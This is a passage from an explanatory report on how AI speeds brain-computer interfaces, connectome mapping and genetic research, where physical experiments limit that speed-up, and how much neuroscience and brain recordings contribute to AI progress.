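Data are scarce because a person with an implant must attempt each sentence. The two public benchmarks contain about 12,100 sentences from T12 and 10,900 from Casey. Language models, by comparison, learn from trillions of words. Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) consider the datasets' small size a fundamental limit on decoders.

One remedy is to combine recordings from many people, although brains and the exact placement of electrodes differ from person to person. Researchers usually handle these differences by giving each person a separate small input layer, which converts their signals into a common form, and sharing the rest of the network. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes the first decoder that learned from both T12 and Casey. It performed as well as or better than decoders for one person.

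Some groups build what they call neural foundation models. They train a network on a wide range of brain recordings and then adapt it to one person, much as AI companies train a general language model before specialising it. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, 2026) presents one called BIT, which was trained on recordings from multiple species and kinds of task. It feeds its output into a language model that can process audio. This cut the word error rate for single-network systems from 24.69 to 10.22 percent.

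*MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the error rate again, to 6.9 percent on T12's recordings and 3.6 percent on Casey's public test set, using one model for both people. The model starts from BIT's networks and adds three copies of a speech-recognition model. Two each generate a candidate sentence, and the third checks their evidence against the brain signal. Zhang and colleagues also mention another group's decoder, which six participants share.

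Pooling data across patients could help new patients most, by sparing them weeks of reading prompts. In *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) combined recordings from the brain surface of several patients who were awake during brain surgery. According to Duke School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, as little as five minutes of data from a new patient was then enough for a working decoder. A working decoder is not necessarily good enough for conversation, and nobody in the study was living with the device. Still, the result suggests that later recipients of speech implants will need less training than the first few did.

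### Signals that drift

A decoder may become less accurate within days as electrodes shift slightly and neurons change their behaviour. Scar tissue can also build up. When Willett and colleagues tested their decoder with no training data from the same day, its error rate rose from about 24 to 30 percent. To avoid this increase, the participant, T12, spent an average of 140 minutes a day on data collection and decoder training, including breaks.

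Much of the drift seems simple. In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, a participant controlled a robotic arm by imagining movements. Marks reports that the pattern for each movement kept its shape and shifted only slightly from day to day. If that holds generally, a decoder needs only a small daily correction, not retraining from scratch. Casey's decoder works this way, learning a single adjustment for each day while it keeps training in the background on sentences from the current day and a few earlier ones. It trains on about two-thirds of the new sentences, tests itself on the rest, and keeps a change only if the test score improves. Casey now needs zero to 20 prompted sentences a day.

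This doesn't fix a weakening signal. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, found that signal degradation between sessions explained much of the variation in a decoder's accuracy. The UCLA team, which used EEG, couldn't train a good decoder on one day when the paralysed man had severe phantom pain, so they left that day out.

### Whose words come out

Language models make errors harder to notice. When a decoder without a language model fails, it produces misspelled fragments that are obviously wrong, whereas one with a strong language model tends to produce a fluent sentence that the user never intended. One output that Casey rated only mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener might suspect an error but could hardly guess which words were wrong. The system can also read a sentence aloud in a synthetic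 copy of Casey's voice from before ALS, which would make a mistake more convincing.

Casey's words don't come from the language model alone, because the network gets about 93 percent of his phonemes right before the language model is applied. Khanday's decoder, which used no external language model, still got fewer than a quarter of the characters wrong, and its main problem was finding where one word ended and the next began. The language model has the most influence where the signal is ambiguous. It favours common phrases there, so names, jokes and unusual opinions are probably the most likely to be altered.

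The main safeguard is the user. Casey sees each sentence on a screen and can correct it with his eyes or cursor, or mark it as wrong. He did not rate about 14,000 of his sentences as mostly correct or better, which gives some idea of how much checking he had to do. Someone who was completely paralysed, with no reliable way to signal yes or no, couldn't do this, yet would need the implant most. A copilot that moves objects raises the same problem, because the user needs some way to stop it if it picks up the wrong cup. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control can reduce people's autonomy and frustrate them.

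### What better decoding adds to a person

AI clearly improves BCIs by improving decoding. Whether this leads to greater intelligence depends on what the decoders read. Casey's electrodes pick up instructions to the speech muscles. Willett and colleagues also placed electrodes in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing language, but found almost no usable signal there. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that current speech implants also send nothing back into the brain.

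A healthy person's mouth carries out those instructions about three times as fast as Casey's implant does. People reading aloud get only 1 or 2 percent of words wrong. Further progress in AI could close the gap, letting the user speak about as well as everyone else. Going beyond that would take a device that improved memory or reasoning, and a better speech decoder is not obviously a step towards one.

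Casey has kept a full-time job throughout, which he could hardly have done at seven words a minute. But nothing in the record suggests that the implant has made him better at the work than he was before he fell ill.

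## How AI speeds other brain and genetic research, and what it cannot hurry

A device that improved memory or reasoning would have to work with brain circuits that scientists still understand poorly. AI helps them study those circuits, and its help has been measured best in connectomics, the mapping of every neuron in a piece of brain and the connections (synapses) between them.

### Tracing neurons through a brain

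Mapping starts with the slicing and imaging that Bostrom described for emulation. Researchers cut brain tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. A neuron appears as a small blob that shifts slightly from one image to the next through thousands of slices, and somebody has to work out which blobs belong to the same neuron. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that scientists did this by hand for the first complete map, of a worm with about 300 neurons, and that it took 16 years.

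Neural networks now do most of the tracing. One widely used kind, the flood-filling network, starts from one point inside a neuron. It estimates which neighbouring points belong to the same cell, moves to the edge of the region it has filled, and repeats this until it finds no more of the cell. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons into one (a merge error), and human proofreaders have to fix both. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) explains that merge errors generally take longer to fix, so designers often tune the software to split too much rather than merge too much.

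Galili, Jefferis and Costa (2022), in *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*, estimated that automation had cut the proofreading for the central part of a fruit fly's brain, about 40,000 neurons, from around 2,000 person-years to about 30. Two years later, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, put the proofreading for a map of a whole fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, at around 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, compared with 100 hours at the rate before automation. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's improvement, because many of the additional neurons are small ones in the visual system. The map was also still incomplete, since more than half of the detected receiving ends of synapses were on loose fragments.

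AI has started to take over some of the proofreading too. Proofreading the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord took 29 people three years, or about 44 person-years of work, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Huang and colleagues trained a network on those proofreaders' decisions. In one stage, it could have found 90 percent of the correct joins for 20 percent of the effort. The network also attached 200,000 loose fragments without human review, which saved about four person-years but made the map only 1.3 percentage points more complete. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, have since released more than 716,000 expert decisions from four species to train such models, but they still call proofreading the step that limits the whole field.

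A mouse brain is about a thousand times larger than a fly's, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger again. So far, researchers have mapped only pieces of either. For one piece of mouse visual cortex, AI traced the neurons through roughly 28,000 slices, and people were still proofreading the result when Princeton University (2025) announced it. Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years. More recently, Januszewski and Rieger at Google cut tracing errors by 4.4 percent by adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data, and they say this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to errors, a whole mouse brain would now take about 3,600 person-years to proofread, and a human brain about 3.6 million.

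*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost per mapped neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much bigger than a fish's.

Whole brain emulation needs these maps more than any other form of augmentation does. But a map leaves out most of the molecular detail that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, so modellers also need recordings of the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to help with sophisticated simulations as well as with mapping. But a model has to learn from data, and Zanichelli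 and colleagues say that datasets combining wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare.

### Proteins, devices and genomes

Researchers often record brain activity by giving an animal's neurons the gene for a sensor protein that glows when a neuron fires and calcium enters it. Other proteins act as switches, such as channels that open in response to light and make the neuron fire. Engineers used to improve these proteins by changing a few amino acids, testing the result and repeating the process. A model trained on the versions already tested can predict which untested ones are worth making. In 2019, a team at the California Institute of Technology used this method to find light-sensitive channels so responsive that they could activate neurons in mice without an optical fibre in the brain.

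Researchers can now also design proteins from scratch instead of modifying natural ones. In 2025, a team at Westlake University in China reported computer-designed channels that respond to a cell's voltage and suppress neuron firing. To use such a channel in a person's brain, doctors would have to deliver its gene to the neurons, which would require its own clinical trials.

AI's contribution to the devices themselves is harder to measure. An implant that sends current into the brain has far more possible settings than a patient could try. In 2025, a group from Spain and California used a neural network to choose the settings for an implant in a blind volunteer's visual cortex. The network's settings produced the intended patterns of brain activity better than those chosen by simpler methods, which improves the use of an existing implant. Engineers can also search through electrode layouts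 and chip designs in simulation, but they still have to implant a new electrode and wait to learn how brain tissue reacts to it over five years.

For genetic enhancement, the central tool is the polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is that variant's estimated effect. The accuracy of the estimates depends more on the number of people studied than on the software. Hsu expected an abrupt improvement at about a million people, but this doesn't seem to have happened for years of schooling, a much-studied stand-in for cognitive ability. In 2018, a score based on 1.1 million people explained 11 to 13 percent of the variation in schooling, and in 2022, one based on 3 million explained 12 to 16 percent. This is only an indirect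 test, because schooling depends on much besides ability.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect gene activity. Such predictions should help genome editing more than embryo selection, because editing requires knowing which variants cause a trait, while selection can rely on variants that tend to accompany it. The predictions don't yet show which edits would make a person more intelligent.

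### How fast neural recording improves

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted that scientists would be able to record around 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio (2026) judges in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that their prediction largely came true.

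Later estimates are somewhat faster. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* gives about 7 years, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites Stevenson's revised figure of 6. Its own new fit, using only recordings since 1990, gives 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging with light. But *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) lists imaging trade-offs in timing, signal quality and depth, and the most productive methods rely on sensor proteins that scientists rarely put into human brains.

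AI capability doubles much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In early 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling about every four months since 2023. At that pace, the length would double about 22 times in the 7.4 years that electrode recordings took to double once.

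Doubling the number of neurons recorded isn't equivalent to doubling task length, and it may be less useful than it sounds. Stevenson and Kording found that their predictions of a neuron's firing improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded. Each doubling added about as much accuracy as the one before, so exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded produced only steady gains.

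There is little sign so far that AI has sped up the development of electrodes for recording neurons. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* used versions of one device, a silicon probe called Neuropixels. Better chip fabrication is a likelier explanation for this probe than better AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace in 2035. If that number kept doubling every 5.2 years, scientists would be able to record all the neurons in a human brain around 2155. That date shouldn't be taken literally, but emulation clearly needs faster progress than this trend.

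### Where the time goes

The same imbalance shows up across science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that lab automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

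Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the arithmetic. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. In general, if AI can speed up a share s of the work by a factor k,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s at 0.3 and k at 10, the project runs 1.37 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 1.43 times as fast. If k stands for AI capability, then g, the cross-elasticity from AI to augmentation in the two-equation model, starts at 0.3 in this example and falls to about 0.04 by the time k reaches 10. A model that holds g constant will therefore overestimate how much later advances in AI help.

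In brain-implant research, much of what AI cannot speed up is waiting. Testing whether an electrode still works after two years in a sheep takes two years. Each human operation then needs a surgeon, an operating theatre and time for the patient to recover. A robot can insert the electrode threads faster, but it cannot make the patient's brain heal faster.

Implanting more people speeds up only part of safety follow-up. BrainGate's long safety record covers about 33 person-years of implant use. A company could collect as much in one month by implanting 400 people. It would learn more about common surgical complications, but nothing about problems that take years to appear, such as a seal that fails in the fifth year.

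Approval times vary widely. Synchron's Stentrode was first implanted in a patient in Australia in August 2019 and in a patient in the United States in July 2022. The company announced one-year results from six American patients in September 2024, but more than seven years after its first human use, the device still isn't on the market. BrainGate's first participant received an implant in 2004, and the system is still experimental. Regulators approved the Chinese implant NEO in March 2026, less than two and a half years after surgeons placed the first one in October 2023.

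NEO sits outside the brain tissue and does a fairly simple job, so it isn't a perfect comparison. Still, the difference suggests that money and institutions cause a good part of the delay. A device for healthy people might take longer than any of these, because regulators probably wouldn't accept the same risks for someone who wants a better memory as they do for someone who can't move or speak.

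Genetic enhancement of embryos takes the longest to produce results. A child from an embryo selected today would turn 20 in 2047. Iterated embryo selection would speed up the breeding, but the resulting children would take just as long to grow up.

### If AI does the research

AI that could do all the research itself might change these durations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the possibility of a century of progress in a decade. That would be an average across technologies, so we can't infer from it when any particular one would arrive.

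Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But how soon a given technology follows also depends on how hard it is to build, and almost nobody has tried to work this out. The essay proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then estimating the time or resources needed. Epoch AI knew of only one public example, a study of solar power built by robots. The essay mentions brain uploading as an important case but gives no estimate for it, so confident claims that emulation will arrive "a few years after AGI" have very little support.

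The blogger thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, objects that the exercise holds AI's ability fixed, when self-improvement would keep raising it. AI systems trying to develop a hard technology quickly would make themselves smarter before starting on it. Epoch AI answers that human-level AI at least gives a lower bound, because smarter systems could also build whatever a billion expert-level systems could build in a few years. thezvi doesn't find that bound very useful, but accepts that some experiments with long lead times might have to start early. Such experiments may be most of the difficulty in augmentation.

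Smarter AI could reduce the waiting without making any single test faster. Suppose that each test of an implant design takes two years, one design in four succeeds, and a company tests one at a time. On average, it will wait eight years for a success. If AI helps the company choose better designs, raising the odds to one in two, the average wait falls to four years. If the company also tests four designs in parallel, it falls to about 2.1 years. But the wait can't fall below two years unless the test gets shorter.

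Blekhman describes a company, Capable, that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours, with mouse testing in-house. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system, which also include rapid synthesis and cell testing. So laboratories can do physical work much faster when somebody rebuilds them for speed. A very capable AI could presumably design and run many such laboratories, but a one-day test still can't detect damage that takes years to appear.

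Simulation is the only one of these methods that could remove the wait altogether. A good enough model of a brain with an implant could predict in an afternoon what would happen in the fifth year. Researchers don't have such a model, and Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which biological details it would have to include. Before trusting one, regulators would probably want to compare its predictions with several years of results from real patients, at least for the first devices. A simulation that could predict how an implant changes someone's memory would also be close to an emulation of that person, and emulation is one of the technologies that simulation is meant to speed up.

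A useful cognitive implant for adults therefore seems possible a few years after AGI, if AI makes good first guesses and regulators accept shorter trials. It could easily take a decade or more if they don't. Enhanced children would still need about twenty years to grow up, though a very capable AI might make that wait irrelevant by finding treatments that work in adults.

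## What brain research and brain data give to AI

Brain research could speed up AI even if it never augments anyone. In the two-equation model, people help AI by becoming more capable, and implants don't yet make them more capable. But a neuroscientist might discover how the brain learns something, and an engineer could then copy the method into software. Companies could also train AI on recordings of brain activity, or use a person's brain signals to tell a learning system when it has made a mistake. So far, ideas from brain research have helped AI far more than recordings or brain signals have, and the most important of those ideas are old.

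### Vision and reward

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one exact spot. Others responded to the same angle anywhere within a small area, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested in 1962 that each of these combined the outputs of several cells of the simpler type. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on the two cell types. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a related design, a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. It slid small filters across an image to detect the same patterns at every position, and later layers combined the results.

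This influence is real, and Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) include it in their survey of links between neuroscience and AI. But only part of the design came from the brain. A convolutional network uses the same filter at every position, and real neurons have no known way of doing that. LeCun's team set the filters by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts it. Many neuroscientists doubted that brains could do anything like this. Progress was also slow. Fukushima's network came 18 years after the 1962 paper, and another 32 years passed before a convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then researchers also had fast gaming chips and more than a million labelled photographs.

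AI later helped neuroscience in turn. In 2014, researchers found that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than earlier models did.

Reward learning has a more tangled history. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a related idea into temporal-difference learning, in which a program updates its expectations by an error δ at every step:

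δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received and V is the total reward the program expects from a given situation on. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the program expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After training, the error of +1 comes at the tone, because that is when the expected reward rises. The juice then produces an error of 0, or −1 if it does not arrive.

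In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and fell quiet if the juice didn't come. In a 1997 paper, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that learns from errors in its predictions of reward. The algorithm came from the psychology of animal learning and helped explain the dopamine recordings, rather than being derived from them. An algorithm again came first in 2017, when DeepMind researchers developed programs that learn the whole range of likely rewards instead of the average. In 2020, they and neuroscientists at Harvard reported signs of the same scheme in the dopamine neurons of mice.

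### What today's leading models owe to neuroscience

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and three colleagues made the best-known case for brain-inspired AI in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones, because an algorithm that the brain also uses is more likely to belong in a general intelligence. One of their examples was experience replay, in which a program stores past experiences and learns from them again later, much as the hippocampus seems to replay a rat's route through a maze. DeepMind's Atari-playing program depended on it. However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992, largely to get more use out of each experience.

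In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues argued that AI should learn from the abilities all animals share, not only from human specialities such as language and chess. Animals' abilities to move about and handle a changing world have evolved over more than 500 million years. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must match the skills of a real one.

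Sutton took nearly the opposite view in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, even though his own best-known algorithm has roots in animal psychology. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, methods built on researchers' own understanding of thought were eventually outperformed by general methods that could use more computing power. He acknowledged that modern vision systems still used the notion of convolution. A year later, Google researchers showed that vision systems could partly do without it. Their transformer, which had much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network, did worse when trained on about a million images but matched or outperformed convolutional networks when trained on hundreds of millions.

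Today's leading language models are built on networks of simple units with adjustable connections, an idea taken from the brain. They also build on the work of people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who persisted with neural networks in the 1980s partly because he wanted to understand the brain. Companies fine-tune the models with reinforcement learning, which draws on the psychology of reward. Neuroscience is much harder to find in the more recent advances. Engineers developed attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence, and they built the transformer around it largely because that design trained faster on parallel chips. Shankar and colleagues say that attention mirrors processes in the brain, but even if they are right, a resemblance noticed after the invention didn't speed it up.

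Extra computing power explains only part of recent AI progress, which leaves room for ideas from neuroscience. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60 or 80 percent as a guess at the algorithmic share. But algorithmic progress is a broad category. To isolate the effect of better software, for example, Epoch AI's *capabilities index* compares models' capabilities with the computing used to train them, and "better software" could include anything from cleaner data to a new training method. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories would need computing power more than neuroscience if they find better algorithms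 mainly by running experiments.

Nobody seems to have measured how much neuroscience contributes to AI progress, but made-up numbers can illustrate the scale. Suppose algorithms account for 70 percent of AI progress and current neuroscience supplies 2 percent of the algorithmic part. Shutting down every neuroscience laboratory would then slow AI by 1.4 percent. If AGI were five years away, it would arrive about 26 days later. Neuroscience's true share of recent algorithmic progress could well be lower than 2 percent. Its share over the whole history of AI must be far higher, since the field might not have had neural networks without it.

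### Training models on brain recordings

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) instead proposes keeping existing models and adding brain recordings to their training data. Donoso argues that text contains only what people chose to write down. The brain activity behind a sentence also includes doubts, rejected alternatives and judgements of value, and some of that might show up in a recording. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, accepts that recordings are noisy, expensive and different for each person, so he would use them only where they could help most, such as in teaching a model what people value or how they reason. He also finds very little research on the brain regions that control reasoning and planning, the regions an AI company would presumably care about most.

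Donoso notes that most research of this kind has dealt with vision, hearing, or the brain's responses to rewards and errors. The experiments with language are the most relevant to today's leading models. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) showed that tuning a language model on brain recordings made it better at predicting brain activity. This improvement is useful to neuroscientists but doesn't make the model better at anything else.

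*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) tested whether adjusting speech models to predict brain scans also makes them better at other tasks. The researchers used recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories inside a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow through the brain and took an image every two seconds. They played the same stories to three small speech models and adjusted each model until it could predict the scans. The tuned models then beat the originals on every task except recognising emotions. The tasks included recognising words and working out what a speaker wanted. One tuned model performed nearly as well as an untuned model with more than three times as many parameters.

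The controls make this result fairly convincing. When the researchers shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the stories, tuning made the models worse. Extra training on the audio alone changed almost nothing. But another control weakens the case for improving AI this way. The researchers tuned one of the speech models to predict the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary text model, instead of brain activity. On the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, this worked slightly better, and it needs no scanner. The benefit of brain-tuning also shrank as the models got larger, and all of these models were tiny by current standards.

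Later work has not changed this picture much. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models on several people's brain scans at once. The gains grew with more data but stopped growing once they matched those from tuning on Llama 2. Brain data did better in *BrainWavLM* (2025), by 12.5 percent to 11.1 percent, but the test was how well the model predicted brain activity.

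In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained text models to be bad at predicting brain activity while staying good at predicting words, and compared them with models trained the same way on shuffled brain scans. Across more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost their match with the brain generally did worse. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial to linguistic competence. But activity in the brain's language areas depends on what words mean, so a model that has to discard whatever predicts this activity will probably discard some of the meaning too. That could explain the result even if the scans contain nothing a model couldn't learn from text.

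The researchers also tuned models to match the brain more closely. These models did better than the shuffled-scan models every time, but an AI company would care more about how they compare with the original model. They did better than the original in most settings and worse in some. The largest had about a billion parameters.

A model can also ignore the brain data. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model fMRI data and asked it to reconstruct the story a person was hearing. The model mostly ignored the noisy scans and wrote plausible text, as it would have without them. Any claim that brain data improved a language model therefore needs a control in which the model gets no real brain signal.

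### How much brain data exists

The fMRI dataset used in most of these speech experiments has more data per person than any other public fMRI dataset. Three participants each listened to about 16.1 hours of stories and the other five to about 6.4 hours each, for a total of roughly 80 hours of scans. By comparison, OpenAI trained its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio.

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Reading them aloud at 160 words a minute would take 1.2 billion hours, about 15 million times as long as the scans last.

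| Material | Hours | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Public fMRI collection | 80 | about 6 billion readings |
| Casey's speech implant, if stored in full | 3,800 | about 350 billion readings |
| Whisper's training audio | 680,000 | – |
| Llama 3's training text, read aloud | 1.2 billion | 15 trillion tokens |

This is a lower bound on the amount of brain data, because it leaves out other fMRI collections and the tens of thousands of hours of EEG that hospitals and laboratories have released. Much of the EEG has no record of what the person was seeing, hearing or thinking. But even a million hours of good recordings would be more than a thousand times shorter than the text.

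Hours may also be the wrong unit, since an hour of brain recording contains far more numbers than an hour of speech. Casey's implant produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Over 3,800 hours of use at home, it produced about 1/43 as many numbers as Llama 3 had training tokens, so two hundred users like him would exceed Llama 3's total. However, most of those numbers are noise or repetition, and the rest mainly reflect how he is trying to move his mouth. The sentences he produced in that time contain about two million words, about as many as 20 novels.

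Collecting enough brain data isn't necessarily the main obstacle. At $500 an hour, a plausible price for scanner time, a million hours of fMRI would cost $500 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. But they would first need some reason to think a large model could learn something from the scans that it couldn't learn more cheaply from text.

### Using the brain's reaction to a mistake

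When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a distinctive electrical response within a fraction of a second, without any deliberate effort. EEG can detect this response, called an error-related potential, and researchers have used it to train robots and game-playing programs since at least 2010.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles. Such a robot learns by trial and error, and it learns slowly if the only rewards come from finishing the task, because at first it almost never finishes. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate the probability p that a person had just seen a mistake, and added a term to the robot's reward:

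total reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, a reading of p = 0.8 lowers the robot's reward by 0.09, and a reading of p = 0.1 raises it by 0.12. The robot therefore gets some guidance at every step instead of only at the end.

Without the brain signal, the robot succeeded in 22 percent of attempts. It succeeded in 37 percent with the signal's weight, α, at 0.3, but in only 14 percent with α at 0.5, perhaps because noise in the signal had begun to interfere with learning the task. Results varied greatly between runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports a similar experiment with shorter training, in which the robot succeeded in 39 percent of attempts with brain signals, none without them, and 54 percent with a hand-designed reward. The heaviest weighting worked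 best in that experiment, so nobody can yet predict how much weight to give the signal.

A more serious problem with both experiments is that nobody was watching the robot. During training, the researchers replayed signals from an older dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot. At best, this suggests that a signal of similar quality could help. Testing whether it does would require a person to wear the cap and watch the robot learn, which could take hundreds of thousands of steps. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes a variant that measures blood flow with infrared light and also uses prerecorded signals.

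In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used brain feedback to guide AI image generation. Ten healthy people looked at pictures while wearing an EEG cap, and a decoder correctly identified whether they were satisfied or not 80.7 percent of the time. In the full system, when the decoder detects dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrites the prompt and tries again. With OpenAI's image generator, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65 percent to 92 percent.

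However, the comparison was with the first picture, and more attempts would help even without a brain signal. If each attempt had an independent 65 percent chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one satisfactory picture 88 percent of the time, and three would do so 96 percent of the time. Real retries would do somewhat worse, because a prompt that fails once is probably a hard one. The system also uses the signal only to decide whether to try again, not to train the model.

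A button press is the obvious alternative to an EEG reading, and it conveys more information. A reliable press of "good" or "bad" conveys one bit if the two are equally likely. An EEG reading that is right 80.7 percent of the time conveys about 0.29 bits, so it would take more than three readings to match one press. The EEG signal could be very valuable for someone with advanced ALS who can't press a button. But companies that train large models have plenty of people who can press one, and they also use ratings from other AI models and automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

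Brain feedback might still be useful if it captured reactions that people can't put into words, or if it collected thousands of judgements without tiring anyone. But an error signal shows only that something seemed wrong, not what it was or how to fix it. It also depends on the person noticing the mistake, so it will become less useful as AI systems take on mathematics and software that few people can follow.

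### What would make the channel bigger

Brain research currently does very little to speed up AI. Brain-tuning helps small models but has a cheaper substitute, and feedback from brain signals has not yet outperformed feedback given by pressing a button. Ideas from brain research are harder to dismiss, because they could contribute almost nothing for decades and then lead to something important.

The most valuable discovery would probably be a rule for learning from little data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens, while Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because children also see, touch and act, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model learns from text alone and picks up far more facts. Still, the gap is so large that the brain may well be doing something that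 AI researchers haven't discovered.

Many brain-inspired learning rules exist, but most have worked only on small problems. A convincing one would have to beat well-tuned standard training with the same data and computing, and keep its advantage as models grew. The gains from brain-tuning did not hold up as models grew. Detailed maps of neurons might help researchers find such a rule, and Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that work towards whole brain emulation will often advance neuromorphic AI too. But a learning rule describes how connections change, and a map shows them at only one moment, so researchers would probably need to record the same synapses before and after an animal learned something.

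Such a rule would also help brain implants, whose decoders have to learn from about ten thousand sentences per patient. AI already speeds up brain mapping, so AI and brain research could speed each other up without anyone being augmented. This could happen quickly, because a laboratory can try a published algorithm within days, without surgery or a clinical trial. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they might find an equally good rule by experimenting on other AI systems, long before anyone works out how the brain does it.

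## Whether enhanced researchers would build AI faster

Biology could also speed up AI by making the people who build it more able. In the two-equation model, b measures this link. Its strength depends on how large a gain in ability is possible and how much that gain adds to research. The gain must also arrive before AI can do the research without people. Genetic enhancement is the easiest kind to quantify because parents can already buy a weak form of it.

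### Choosing one embryo in ten

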